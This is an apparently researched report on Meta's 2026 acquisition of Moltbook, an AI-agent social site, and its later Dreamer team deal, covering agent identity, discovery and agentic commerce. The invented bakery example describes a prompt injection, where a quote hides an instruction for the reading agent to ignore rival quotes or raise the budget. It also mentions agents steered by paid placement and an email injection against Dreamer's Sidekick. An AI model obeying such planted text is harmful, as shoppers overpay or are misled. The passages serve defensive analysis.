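Each Moltbook agent had a name, a profile page and an API key. Moltbook warned agents that "your API key is your identity" and that they must never send it to any other site. Agents therefore couldn't use the key to prove who they were elsewhere, so Moltbook issued temporary identity tokens. Apidog's *How to Use Moltbook API for AI Agents* lists one function for creating such a token and another for checking it. The agent requested a token from Moltbook and passed it to the outside service, which checked with Moltbook that the token was valid, without ever seeing the key. AgentBets, a guide for people whose agents bet on future events in prediction markets, considered this Moltbook's most important feature for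 its readers.

The tokens are closer to what Shah described than anything on the discussion boards, because other businesses could rely on them even if they had no interest in the posts. But a valid token shows only that the sender controls a certain Moltbook account. The token would look the same if the owner had since replaced the language model behind the account or were typing the messages personally.

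**Ownership.** Once an owner had claimed an agent on X, the agent's profile showed the owner's X name, biography and follower count, and whether X had verified the account. Other agents could read this automatically before deciding whether to trust that agent. Moltbook said that it allowed one agent per X account to limit spam, and that claiming an agent made its owner accountable for its behaviour.

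Linking an agent to an X account probably provides enough accountability for gossip on a discussion board. But a customer who has lost a deposit needs a legal name and an address, and an X account may not contain either. Meta was better placed than Moltbook to identify who was behind an agent, since many of its users have had accounts under their own names for years, and businesses pay it for advertising and messaging. It could have tied agents to those accounts without buying Moltbook, so the link to X is unlikely to have been valuable in itself.

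**Abilities.** Information about what agents could do was the weakest part. When an agent registered, it supplied a short description of itself, with "What you do" as the suggested content. Moltbook's instructions set out no standard list of skills, prices or places served, and no check on whether the description was true. The site kept a score of the votes each agent received, but an agent could win votes with entertaining posts without being able to book anything.

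Agents could not search the descriptions either. Moltbook's search covered only posts and comments, which it matched by meaning, so a search for "how agents handle memory" could find a post that used different words. An agent had to know another agent's name to open its profile. In the example, the customer's agent could find plumbers' agents only if they had written about plumbing or if other members recommended them, and Li and colleagues had found that asking for recommendations almost never worked.

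Moltbook's directory is "always-on" in the sense that a website is. Its servers stored profiles and messages that any agent could read at any hour. The agents themselves were often unreachable between visits, which were meant to be at least four hours apart. An agent can also stop when its owner shuts the laptop it runs on, and the instructions describe no way for Moltbook to restart one.

Private messages were especially slow, because the recipient first had to approve a request to talk. If two agents each visited exactly every four hours, the recipient would approve the request on its next visit. The sender would see the approval four hours after asking and write its message, which the recipient would read on its following visit, between four and eight hours after the request. Owners could speed this up by sending their agents to the site between scheduled visits, but that required the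 human attention that the agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

Public conversation was quicker, but Moltbook limited each agent to one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments a day. Those limits are sensible for preventing spam on a discussion site, though a busy shop's agent would use up its 50 comments in a morning.

Moltbook had working accounts and a simple form of owner verification, but it still lacked a way to search for agents by ability and the fast, reliable contact that agents need to do business. This fits Meta's wording, which praised the team's approach and called it a step. It also means Meta could not have put Moltbook's directory into WhatsApp or Instagram without developing it further.

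### What Meta left open

Meta did not name any product that would come out of the purchase or set a date for one. The Next Web raised a possible connection with the AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, but noted that Meta had not stated any such plan.

Meta also did not say which agents it would allow into a future directory, and the directory's usefulness depends heavily on that choice. If Meta admitted only its own agents, it could control their quality and security, but almost none of Moltbook's existing members would qualify. If it admitted any company's agents, the customer's agent in the example could reach any plumber, but Meta would be running a service for agents built on its competitors' models. The promise of agentic experiences for "everyone" fits either policy, because it refers to the people who use agents, not the companies that make them.

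Meta announced no long-term plan for the site. When it bought Manus, it promised to keep selling the Manus service, but its statement about Moltbook contains no similar promise. Curry (2026), in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands*, thought that Meta might keep the site open or take it offline and use it for research. The only guidance came from Shah, who wrote in the internal post that existing customers could keep using Moltbook for now. Axios gave no closing date but reported that Shah had "signaled the arrangement is temporary", a phrase that Roth (2026) also quotes in *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-like network for AI agents*.

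## How commentators explained the purchase, March 2026

Meta had explained the purchase in two sentences and named no product. During March 2026, commentators offered five explanations of their own. Some thought that Meta mainly wanted the two founders, or that it had bought a famous name and little else. Others thought the purchase was a first step towards a system for identifying and finding agents. The most ambitious explanations were that Meta wanted agents to work across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, or to buy and sell there on people's behalf.

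Several of these explanations can be true at once. Meta could have hired the two founders because it wanted a directory, and wanted the directory because it hoped to earn money from agents that shop. But the explanations differ on what Meta needed to keep. If it wanted only the founders, it could close Moltbook as soon as they arrived, but if it wanted publicity, it would need to keep using the name.

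### Two new employees, a month after OpenAI hired Steinberger

The Associated Press report in Fortune called OpenAI's hiring of Peter Steinberger "a similar move". The Next Web treated OpenClaw and Moltbook as two halves of one experiment, which the two largest companies in consumer AI had split between them.

Meta's conduct fits a deal made to hire the team. Its statement praised the team, and it gave the founders a start date but gave no plans for the site beyond keeping it open temporarily.

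The evidence that Meta was responding to OpenAI is weaker. The argument is based on timing, and neither Meta's statement nor the published parts of Vishal Shah's internal post mention OpenAI or Steinberger. Meta had also agreed in December to buy the AI agent company Manus, so it had reasons to want people who work on agents before Steinberger chose an employer.

If Meta was responding to OpenAI, it got the less useful of the two projects. Steinberger had written OpenClaw, a program that carries out work on its owner's computer, whereas Moltbook gave such programs somewhere to post. Reece (2026), a software developer who blogs about the industry, found Moltbook "crazy and interesting" but was not sure it suited Meta "in the way that OpenClaw might've". Cyprus Mail (2026) noted that Sam Altman had drawn the same distinction in February.

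Schlicht and Parr, Moltbook's founders, had experience that the Manus engineers lacked. A Manus agent works alone on its own virtual computer, whereas Schlicht and Parr had persuaded thousands of people to connect agents to a shared site. They had then seen how the agents, and people impersonating agents, dealt with spam, scams and each other. That experience would be useful to a company planning any service where agents interact.

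Wanting to hire the founders doesn't explain why Meta bought the company. OpenAI hired Steinberger and left OpenClaw as an open-source project, and Meta could have made two job offers instead. Meta may have chosen a purchase because it pays founders for what they have already built, which can persuade people who would turn down a salary. A purchase also keeps the site away from rivals. Meta never disclosed the price, which would help show how important hiring was. A few million dollars would look like a signing bonus, but a few hundred million would suggest that Meta wanted more than the founders.

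### A purchase of attention

Moltbook was famous. Reece quotes TechCrunch as saying that OpenClaw excited the tech community, while Moltbook "broke containment" and reached people who had never heard of OpenClaw. In *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots*, Noles (2026) joked that a funny idea between friends could now become a likely buyout target.

Commentators who scorned the site concluded that Meta had nothing else to buy. Engadget called it "completely ridiculous". Gizmodo wrote that most of the site's viral moment "was manufactured", and cited *MIT Technology Review* for the stronger claim that people had a hand in all of its content. *Meta closes deal for ‘particularly uninteresting’ Moltbook as agentic AI commerce explodes* (2026) quoted the February verdict of Meta's own technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, in its headline.

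SiliconSnark's *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026) asked whether Zuckerberg had bought the startup for publicity. SiliconSnark is a satirical site, and the article is unreliable on the facts. It dates the announcement to Monday instead of Tuesday and says Meta talked about creators, whom Meta's statement does not mention. But the question was reasonable. By March 2026 Meta had spent billions of dollars on a new AI division that had yet to release a model, and buying a well-known agent site could make the company look active in a field where others were ahead.

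But Meta did little to publicise the deal. MediaPost's *Why Meta's Moltbook Acquisition Changes All* notes that Meta published no official blog post and only confirmed the news to reporters, whereas it had announced the Manus deal publicly. A company buying attention would normally publicise the purchase more, and would probably choose a site less famous for fakes and a leaked database.

Meta didn't need Moltbook's members either. Wiz had counted about 17,000 human owners in early February, while Meta's apps have roughly 3.6 billion daily users. Moltbook's membership had grown by March, but it would have been easy to lose, because an owner can quickly delete Moltbook's instructions or send the agent to a rival site. People on Facebook have a stronger reason to stay, because their friends and old photographs are there.

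The critics' argument was stronger on the technology. One person had made the site with an AI in a weekend, so Meta had little reason to pay for the code. Meta may still have valued the idea behind the site, which Shah's post emphasised.

### A start on identity and discovery

The Decoder asked why Meta wanted Moltbook after researchers had dampened the excitement about it, and pointed to Shah's internal post about a registry of verified agents. Of the five explanations, only this one had support from inside Meta in March's reporting.

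MediaPost compared such a registry to a phonebook for agents, or to the internet's domain name system. The domain name system lets people reach a website by typing its name, because it looks up the numerical address of the computer that holds the site. A similar system for agents could take a name such as "Alder Bakery's agent" and return a way to contact that agent.

MediaPost overstated the case when it wrote of infrastructure "that all other AI agents must use to communicate", because agents don't have to use Moltbook. OpenClaw agents could already send email and messages, and two companies can connect their agents directly. The domain name system is also useful partly because no single company runs all of it, and a website's owner can move it to another host and keep its name. A Moltbook name belongs to Moltbook, so a bakery that relied on one would depend on whoever owned the site.

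The same article suggests that Meta, which built its business on the human "social graph", a record of who is connected to whom, might now control one for bots. Facebook uses its record of people's friendships to help choose what to show them. A similar record for agents could be valuable if it showed which agents had done business together and whether the deals had gone well, because other agents could use that history to choose suppliers. Moltbook's record held mostly comments on strangers' posts. Over nine in ten comments in the site's first days got no reply, so the record contained few relationships to learn from.

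Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that how agents will communicate is a pressing question, and that Moltbook "appears to have done that". This was true in the narrow sense that agents could read and answer each other's messages, but Moltbook had not shown that they could reach or keep an agreement.

#### The objection from weak verification

Shah's praise puzzled developers. Moltbook's reputation made it an odd base for an identity system. In *Meta acquires Moltbook*, a thread that mmayberry opened on a forum for programmers, a user called 3rodents had thought of the site as a kind of joke because so many people there were pretending to be agents. The user reasoned that Meta must have wanted either the verification technology or someone who had worked on it, but could find no sign of such technology on the site. Gal Nagli of Wiz had been blunter in a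 February report by Fortune (2026), saying there was no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post.

How damaging the objection is depends on what the system has to prove. Someone who receives a message from an agent might want to know:

- who will answer for it
- whether it really comes from the account named on it
- whether software or a person wrote it
- whether the owner has authorised what it proposes

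Moltbook's critics focused on whether software or people wrote the posts, because the site's appeal depended on the answer. A shop has much less reason to care whether a customer or their agent placed an order, as long as it comes from the right account and the customer has agreed to pay. The people who spoiled Moltbook as a spectacle by posing as agents would therefore do little harm in a business directory, provided they posed only as their own agents.

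Moltbook's open database had also made it possible to impersonate somebody else's agent, which is much more serious. In an online shop, a similar flaw would let a stranger order goods in a customer's name. Moltbook had closed the database, but any site that stores its members' API keys is still an attractive target.

Pavan Madduri, an engineer at the industrial supplier W.W. Grainger, told TechRound that agents need cryptographic proof of identity. The usual method is a digital signature. The agent signs each message with a private key that it never sends to anyone, and the directory publishes a matching public key that can be used to check signatures but not to create them. A thief who copied the whole directory would get only public keys and could not pose as any of the agents, but one who broke into an owner's computer could still pose as that owner's agent.

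Madduri also expected cryptographic identity to help against prompt injection, but it would help less there. A dishonest merchant can still sign a message containing hidden commands, and the signature only identifies the sender. Philip Miller, an AI strategist at Progress Software, listed verified identity as one of several requirements, along with limits on what each agent may do, records that people can audit, and isolation so that an agent can't reach other systems.

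Moltbook used an X account to identify who was responsible, the first question on the list, and had no way to show what an owner had authorised. This verification was too weak to be worth buying as a finished product. Shah's account makes more sense if Meta was buying early experience of the problem and planned to build a better system itself. That explanation again depends on the founders' value to Meta, which could then discard nearly everything they had made.

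### One agent across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp

Some commentators connected the deal with Meta's existing apps. In TechRadar's *Meta buying social network for AI bots Moltbook should worry anyone*, Eric Hal Schwartz quoted Neal Riley, who leads AI innovation at the consultancy The Adaptavist Group. Riley called the deal a logical way to prepare for "the positive and negative repercussions of agent users", whose arrival many people now considered inevitable. Simplified, a company that sells marketing tools, went furthest. Its blog described agents shopping as "first-class participants" on all three apps, but offered no evidence that Meta had such a plan.

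Agents could have accounts on Meta's apps and post in the feed, as on Moltbook. Alternatively, a person could have one agent that works for them in the background across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, without necessarily posting anything. Zuckerberg's remarks to investors in January suggested the second approach. He said people would soon open Meta's apps and find "an AI that understands you", which could also show or create content for them.

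#### What a cross-app agent would need

Suppose Maya has saved a restaurant's post on Instagram, has a birthday event on Facebook, and talks to five friends in a WhatsApp group. She asks her agent to arrange a dinner at the restaurant on a night when everyone is free.

The agent first has to match the three accounts to the same person. Maya may use her full name on Facebook and a nickname on Instagram, while WhatsApp identifies her by a phone number. If she links the accounts, Meta can connect these identifiers and then give the agent one identity in all three apps.

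Permissions have to be narrower than a single yes or no. Maya might let the agent read her saved posts but ask it to show her any message before sending it, and she might not let it spend money at all. Meta cannot read personal WhatsApp chats because they are encrypted, so an agent on Meta's servers would not see the group's conversation unless Maya passed it on. An agent on her phone could read it, but her friends might object because they had agreed to talk to Maya, not to her software.

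The agent also needs a memory that carries over between apps. If Maya mentions on WhatsApp that a friend is vegetarian, the agent should use that information when it looks at the restaurant's menu on Instagram. It must also keep some information separate, so that a surprise party planned in one app does not appear as a suggestion on a shared screen in another. European Union law requires Meta to get a user's consent before combining personal data from its separate services.

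Finally, the agent has to reach the five friends. It could message each of them and wait for a reply, as Maya would. If the friends had agents too, Maya's agent could ask those agents which evenings were free and have an answer in seconds. It would first need to find the right agents, confirm whom they belonged to and learn what they were allowed to reveal.

Moltbook is relevant only to that last step. Meta already controlled the accounts, the permission settings and the data that a memory would draw on, and it could connect them without buying another company. It also had a head start over Moltbook in reaching friends' agents, because Facebook and WhatsApp already record who Maya's friends are. A directory of strangers would therefore help her agent more with the restaurant than with her friends.

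#### How well the evidence fits

Meta had good reason to want a cross-app agent. On Meta's 28 January call, finance chief Susan Li said the Meta AI assistant was available in more than 200 markets, but that people reached it through different apps. In India and Indonesia they mostly used WhatsApp, while in the United States Facebook was a stronger source of use. Li also said early tests of personalised answers had increased engagement. An assistant that used the same information about a person in every app would build on both findings.

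When an analyst asked whether Meta needed a leading general model of its own, Zuckerberg also said he wanted to control the underlying technology so that Meta could design its products without being "constrained to what others in the ecosystem are building". He was talking about language models, but the same reasoning would favour owning the system through which agents meet.

None of this refers to Moltbook, which launched on the day of the call. The cross-app explanation describes Meta's general ambition well, but it would also fit Meta buying almost any other agent startup.

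Schwartz objected to the other possibility, that Meta would let agents post among people. He argued that social media works because users believe they are seeing other people's thoughts, and that Meta had reassured them for years by describing its efforts to remove bots. Agents can keep replying indefinitely, so they could fill a feed with posts and replies that look lively but are dull to read.

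Spam had quickly flooded Moltbook, and a human feed with the same problem would lose readers and the advertising revenue on which Meta depends. Schwartz acknowledged that Meta did not necessarily intend this future, and expected the company to present Moltbook as a research tool. He did think that agents would need some way to communicate, and gave the example of a travel assistant negotiating with booking systems, which would not affect the human feed.

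### Agentic commerce and advertising to agents

In agentic commerce, an agent finds, negotiates or pays on behalf of a shopper or merchant. The Keyword described the Moltbook deal as part of Meta's expansion of agent infrastructure "across advertising and commerce products". Mueller told SiliconANGLE that Meta earns most of its money from ads, and that a shopping agent needs to know which products are still available. "Maybe Moltbook's technology can provide a way," he said.

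#### What Zuckerberg had told investors

In January, Zuckerberg had promised investors new shopping tools that would work in Meta's feeds and in messages between customers and businesses, and would greatly increase what people can do in WhatsApp. When an analyst asked about long-term income, he named shopping and commerce among the things that excited him. He also expected Meta AI to earn money from subscriptions and advertising once it was large enough.

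Meta already charged merchants at two points before a sale. Some businesses bought ads that open a chat when a customer taps on them, and Li said that US revenue from these ads had grown by more than 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Businesses also paid to send messages on WhatsApp, and these payments had passed an annual rate of $2 billion. Online shops had contributed more to the quarter's growth than any other group of advertisers. If agents took over part of shopping, Meta would want to keep charging these merchants.

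But Zuckerberg described tools that search "the businesses in our catalogue". Such a tool needs only the shopper's agent and an up-to-date list of goods. It could answer Mueller's question about availability without agents talking to each other. A directory of merchants' agents becomes useful when the answer is not on a list, as with a cake baked to order.

#### An illustration: a birthday cake for under $60

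The people, prices and fees in this example are invented. A shopper wants a chocolate cake without nuts for twelve people, delivered by Saturday, and will spend at most $60.

1. The shopper gives the agent these conditions.
2. The agent searches a directory for bakeries that deliver to the address. It finds twelve and sends the request to the agents of three.
3. Each bakery's agent checks its prices and how busy the kitchen is, then sends a quote.
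4. The agent compares the quotes and shows the shopper the ones that meet the conditions.
5. The shopper approves one, and the agent pays.
6. The bakery delivers the cake.

The agent receives these quotes:

| Bakery | Cake | Delivery | Total | Earliest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $44 | $8 | $52 | Saturday |
| Birch | $50 | $8 | $58 | Saturday |
| Cedar | $39 | $6 | $45 | Sunday |

Cedar is the cheapest but would deliver a day late. Alder and Birch both meet the conditions, and the agent recommends Alder because it costs $6 less. The shopper approves and pays $52.

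If Meta ran the directory and the payment system, it could charge at four points:

| What Meta sells | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on three enquiries at 25 cents each | The three bakeries | $0.75 |
| A guaranteed place among the three | Birch | $1.50 |
| An ad for candles beside the quotes | A candle seller | $0.40 |
| Handling the payment, at 2% of $52 | Alder | $1.04 |
| Total | | $3.69 |

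At these rates, Meta would need about 545 million such purchases a year to add 1% to its 2025 revenue. That is about 1.5 million a day, or one for every 2,400 people who use its apps daily. This suggests agentic commerce could matter to Meta even if most people seldom used it. The actual gain would be smaller, though, because some of these shoppers would otherwise have tapped a bakery's Instagram ad, which Meta already gets paid for.

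The candle ad is ordinary because a person sees it. Advertising to the agent is harder, because a photograph of a beautiful cake doesn't affect software that compares totals and delivery days. Birch could win the sale by taking $7 off its price for this customer, bringing its total to $51, a dollar below Alder's. Meta might charge for delivering that offer to the agent. But the discount would leave Birch with less to spend on ads, and the shopper would get most of the benefit.

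The guaranteed place creates a conflict of interest. It gets Birch into the comparison ahead of nine bakeries the agent never asked, one of which might have charged $45 and delivered on Saturday. The conflict is worse if Birch can also pay to be the recommended choice. A shopper who trusts the agent and approves its first suggestion would then spend $6 more than necessary. Jim Carucci, the founder of CASCADR, warned TechRound of "massive undue influence on what people consume" if Meta or anyone else could subtly steer such agents. Ads on Meta's apps are labeled, but shoppers would see no label for a bakery the agent left out.

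#### Where the purchase can go wrong

Suppose a fourth agent, calling itself Dogwood Cakes, offers a cake for $35 on Saturday. No such bakery exists, and the agent's owner disappears with the money. Having owners claim their agents on X, as Moltbook did, would not prevent this, because the fraudster can open an X account and truthfully claim the agent. The directory would have to confirm that the business exists, for example by checking its registration and bank account. The payment system could also hold the money until the cake arrives.

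A real bakery might cheat as well. Birch's quote could include a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to ignore the other quotes or raise the limit to $90, and the shopper wouldn't see it. Simon Ninan of the data company Hitachi Vantara warned TechRound that harmless-looking text can work like a command.

The safest way to protect the budget is to enforce it outside the language model. If the payment system refuses any charge above $60 and waits for the shopper to tap a button, an agent that has accepted the false instruction still cannot overspend. It could still recommend Birch for a bad reason, since $58 is within the limit. That kind of manipulation is much harder to detect, and the shopper might never learn that Alder was cheaper.

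Finally, the cake may arrive with walnuts. The shopper remembers asking for no nuts, but the order Alder's agent received doesn't mention them. The shopper's agent may have left the condition out, or the bakery's agent may have lost it. Miller asked who is responsible "when an agent persuades, recruits, or transacts", and listed as candidates the maker of the tool, the business that deploys it, the person operating it and the platform. Signed copies of the request, the quote and the approval would at least show where the condition was lost. The shopper could use a directory that ties each agent to an owner to find out whom to contact about a refund, but not who owes it.

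#### Whether Moltbook supplied the missing part

Meta was also looking at payments. Finance Magnates' *Meta Buys Viral Social Media Where Bots Talk to Each Other* cites the fintech commentator Simon Taylor on the company's work with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Taylor thought Meta was more interested in expanding payments across its platforms than in inventing a currency. Such a system could handle the $52 in the example, but Taylor was discussing payments in general, not a plan for Moltbook's agents.

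Other companies were developing the same parts in forms that any business can adopt. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, a talk by engineers from three payment and software companies, describes several protocols, which are shared rules for how programs communicate. MCP lets an agent discover the tools it can use, UCP covers checkout, and MPP and x402 handle payments between machines. A bakery that supports such protocols can sell to agents from many companies. It would join a directory owned by Meta only if enough customers' agents looked there, so Meta's billions of users matter more than anything Moltbook had built.

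The founders' background at Octane AI is some evidence that Meta was interested in shopping, but neither Meta's statement nor the published parts of Shah's post mention shopping, payments or ads. Moltbook's search also could not have produced the list of bakeries at the start of the example.

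## The Dreamer deal of 23 March 2026, and the three deals compared

Thirteen days after Meta confirmed the Moltbook deal, it hired the whole team of Dreamer, a startup that helps people without technical training make their own AI agents. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), announced the hiring in an internal post on 23 March 2026, and Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reported it the same day. Meta did not buy Dreamer, though some writers list it with Manus and Moltbook as an acquisition.

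### What Dreamer made

David Singleton, Hugo Barra and Nicholas Jitkoff started Dreamer in 2024 under the name /dev/agents. They had met at Google in the early days of Android. Singleton later became chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Barra left Google for the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi and then ran Meta's virtual reality business from 2017 to 2021, according to heise's *Meta Platforms strengthens AI initiative with return of notable former employees*. Jitkoff, Dreamer's chief design officer, had helped design Google's Chrome OS and had worked at Meta.

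They released a test version of Dreamer about a month before the deal. It is built around a personal agent called the Sidekick, which helps its user with everyday tasks and also writes new agents and small apps. In Latent Space's *Dreamer*, an episode of a podcast for AI engineers, Singleton described how the Sidekick makes one:

1. The user explains in ordinary words what the app should do and, if necessary, where to find the information.
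2. The Sidekick checks which agents the user already has and which outside services it can reach, then makes a plan. If it lacks something essential, it refuses and tells the user what is missing.
3. It writes the code and describes its progress in plain English.
4. It tests the app and fixes the errors it finds. A first version often takes 10 to 15 minutes, and later changes are much quicker.
5. Dreamer runs the finished app on its own servers. The user can share it with friends or publish it in a gallery, where other people can copy it and ask their own Sidekicks to change it.

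Singleton had made an app this way for a ski weekend with friends at Big Sky, a resort in Montana. It showed which lifts were open, the weather forecast, the group's accommodation and a list of restaurants that one friend had put together. He sent the others a link, and they could use the app on their phones without joining Dreamer. During the weekend they entered what each had spent, and at the end they pressed a button to see who owed whom. They then paid each other outside Dreamer.

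The lift information came from Ski Bum, one of Dreamer's "tools". A tool connects agents to an outside service, so an app can use live data or take an action such as sending an email. Dreamer had made tools for Gmail, Google search and several sports leagues. It let outside programmers add others after a review, and paid them according to how much agents used their tools. Singleton compared this to Android, which became far more useful once other companies could write apps for it.

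The ski app mostly displayed information, but other users had made agents that acted for them. One user's to-do list could complete some of its own items. The user connected it to Granola, a meeting notes service, and then promised in a meeting to introduce a job candidate to someone. The promise appeared on the list, which passed it to a recruiting agent the user had built earlier, and that agent made the introduction. Singleton had heard the story from a colleague that morning, so it is a secondhand anecdote, told by the seller, and doesn't show how often such chains of agents work.

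In Dreamer, the to-do list could contact the recruiting agent only through the Sidekick, which checked each request against the permissions the user had given. Singleton compared the Sidekick to the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls what every other program may do. A kernel enforces fixed rules, but if the Sidekick's language model makes some of these decisions, a hidden instruction in an email might still cause it to approve a request it should refuse.

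Dreamer was small. According to its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents*, thousands of people had used the test version and built thousands of agents. Dreamer admitted people from a waiting list and gave priority to those keen to build things and report back, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many ordinary people would want to make an agent.

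### Hiring the team without buying the company

heise's article opens by saying that Meta "has acquired another AI startup", and a few paragraphs later explains that this was apparently not a complete takeover. The Star's *Meta hires Dreamer’s founders in latest bet* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report in full, gives the terms:

- Dreamer's team joined MSL to work on AI agents and related projects.
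- Meta received a non-exclusive licence to use Dreamer's technology, so Dreamer may license it to other companies too.
- Dreamer remained a separate legal entity.
- Its backers would receive more than they had invested.

Dreamer publicly confirmed the hiring and the licence. The other details come from one person familiar with the matter, and Meta declined to comment. The licence was missing from the first accounts. Stocktwits' *Meta Hires Ex-Google, Ex-Stripe Dreamer Team Sans Tech For Superintelligence Push* cites an early version of Bloomberg's report in which a source said the deal did not include the technology.

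Neither company disclosed what Meta paid. Dreamer had raised $56 million in 2024 at a valuation of $500 million, so those investors bought about a ninth of the company. If they all made a profit, they received more than $56 million in total. Meta could still have paid much less than $500 million, because startup investors usually have the right to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything.

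Wang had invested his own money in Dreamer's 2024 round, before he worked for Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acqui-hires the co-founders of agentic AI startup Dreamer* (2026). He ran the division that gained the team and may also have profited from the deal. Meta has not publicly explained how it handled that conflict of interest.

Mark Zuckerberg and Nat Friedman, who led MSL's product work, also knew the product. Singleton had shown it to them earlier in the year, and wrote that they shared a vision in which billions of people could create their own software. The founders may also have doubted that a small company could keep up. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks and an early backer of Dreamer, told Bloomberg that the hardest thing for an AI startup is that "it's shifting sands".

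The deal was still secret when Singleton gave the Latent Space interview, which came out on 20 March. In it he offered $10,000 for the best new tool added by mid-April and invited inventive users to work with the team for pay. Three days later, Latent Space added a note saying it had recorded the episode before the announcement.

### Why Meta might have chosen this form

In a licence-and-hire deal, a startup's employees leave to join a larger company. The licence lets them keep using the code and designs they made at the startup, which still owns them. Without the licence, the startup's shareholders could accuse the new employer of taking their property. The larger company usually pays for the licence, and the startup passes the money on to its investors. The reported terms of the Dreamer deal fit this pattern, although nobody has published the contract.

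Meta has never said why it preferred this to a purchase. The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions* says Meta was "likely" trying to avoid antitrust scrutiny and was almost certainly more interested in the people than in the technology. In the United States, companies must notify the government before a large purchase and then wait, normally for 30 days. Hiring people does not trigger this requirement, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, because the seller keeps the technology and can license it to others.

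A regulator would probably have had little reason to block the purchase of a month-old product with a few thousand users. Meta may simply have wanted to avoid the wait, during which a rival could have approached the founders. This form of deal also offers less protection from regulators than it seems to. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's hiring of most staff at the AI company Inflection as a merger, though it then cleared the deal.

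Meta may also have wanted to avoid Dreamer's liabilities. A company that buys a startup takes over its debts, contracts and any lawsuits against it. Dreamer handled its users' email and calendars, owed money to the programmers whose tools people used, and had just promised a prize. If Dreamer stayed a separate company, those obligations would normally stay with it.

Meta was less cautious with Moltbook, which it had agreed to buy outright less than two weeks earlier even though the site had left its members' data open to strangers. It could instead have hired Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr and licensed their code, as it later did with Dreamer.

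The difference might mean that Meta wanted Moltbook itself, because a licence to the code would not have given Meta the site's name, its accounts or the agents that visited it every few hours. But buying may also have been the easier option because Moltbook was only six weeks old. Its undisclosed price could have been low enough that Meta did not have to notify the government, and the company may have had few owners to satisfy besides its two founders.

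### Manus, Moltbook and Dreamer compared

In late March 2026 the three deals stood as follows:

| | Manus | Moltbook | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 29 December 2025 | 10 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Legal form | Purchase | Purchase | Hiring of the team and a non-exclusive licence |
| Price | Reportedly more than $2 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| People | Xiao Hong and about 100 staff | Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr | David Singleton, Hugo Barra, Nicholas Jitkoff and their team |
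| Place in Meta | Under Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer | MSL | MSL |
| Product | An agent that does office work on a virtual computer | A discussion site for agents | A service for making agents and small apps |
| Users or revenue | Revenue run rate of $125 million | 2.8 million agents by its own count, under 200,000 of them with verified owners | Thousands of users |
| Possible part in an agent system | Doing tasks | Identifying and finding other agents | Letting people build agents |

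Manus was the only one of the three with a substantial business and a service Meta had promised to keep selling. Meta hired the people who ran Dreamer's service but did not buy the company.

Like Manus and most of Moltbook's agents, Dreamer depended on other companies' language models. Singleton told Latent Space that Dreamer chose among the best available, naming Anthropic's Opus and one of OpenAI's models as examples. So the three deals gave Meta software and experience that it could later combine with a model of its own, but not the competitive model it still lacked in March.

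### Whether the three deals formed one plan

The last row of the table makes it easy to imagine a plan that combines the three deals. A person could describe an agent to something like Dreamer's Sidekick, the agent could work on one of Manus's virtual computers, and it could find a bakery's agent through a directory based on Moltbook. *Meta Superintelligence Labs Acquires Dreamer Team to Pioneer the Personal Agent OS*, an anonymous newsletter, called the deals a "strategic playbook" and predicted that Meta would use them to bypass traditional app stores and operating systems.

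Dreamer seems to fill some of the gaps in Moltbook. Moltbook had no dependable list of what its members could do, but when Dreamer's Sidekick built an agent, it recorded the agent's functions in a form it could use later. Agents on Moltbook often stopped when their owners closed their laptops, while Dreamer's ran on the company's servers. Moltbook agents also followed instructions they fetched from a remote site, whereas a Dreamer agent's requests to other agents went through the Sidekick.

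But these features worked only among the agents in one person's account. An agent that deals with a stranger's agent can't rely on a shared Sidekick to check both sides. Someone still has to establish who owns the other agent and what it is allowed to agree to. Meta vice president Vishal Shah had praised Moltbook's team for working on this problem. Dreamer's engineers could help build a system to establish these things, but they had not built one before the deal.

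Manus and Dreamer overlap more than the table suggests. Like Manus, Dreamer could start an agent on its own virtual computer to research a subject or complete a job, and people used both products to plan trips. A company buying one part at a time would have had little need for both. Meta may have wanted Manus for businesses and Dreamer for consumers, which fits what Meta said about Manus in January and what Dreamer's founders said about their product.

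Meta cannot have planned all three deals in advance, because Moltbook did not exist when Meta agreed to buy Manus. The deals also began differently. Manus was already looking for investors when Meta approached it. Moltbook became famous over a weekend and was part of Meta's AI division six weeks later. Dreamer's founders had known Wang since at least 2024, and one of them had been a senior executive at Meta.

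The way Meta divided the teams is further evidence that the three deals were not part of a single project. Xiao was to report to Olivan, while the founders of Moltbook and Dreamer went to Wang's division. Schlicht and Parr were due to start there a week before Dreamer's team joined, so those two groups could easily have worked together, but Meta did not announce that they would.

Meta did not publicly connect the three deals. Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE mentioned Manus and Moltbook in their reports on Dreamer, but only as background, and the published parts of Wang's post mention neither company. Wang described the agents Meta was building as "truly personalised and always-on", and wrote that they would be able to work across "surfaces and wearables". "Surfaces" is an industry word for the places where people use a product, such as an app or a screen, and Meta's wearables include its smart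 glasses. Wang's description supports the view that Meta wanted a person to have one agent across its apps and devices. It is the clearest statement of that aim from inside Meta in March, but Wang was writing about Dreamer's team, not Moltbook's.

Meta had also used "always-on" in its statement about Moltbook, to describe a directory. The repetition is weak evidence of a common design, since any company selling agents would want them to work around the clock.

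The evidence supports a looser strategy than a plan to assemble one system. Meta had decided that agents mattered, had a great deal of money to spend on them, and took promising teams when it could get them. Wang wrote in the same post that "our conviction in agents is stronger than ever". The three deals look like parts of one system, but almost any three agent startups would, because most of them help agents do tasks, communicate or reach new users.

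## China's order to undo the Manus purchase, January to August 2026

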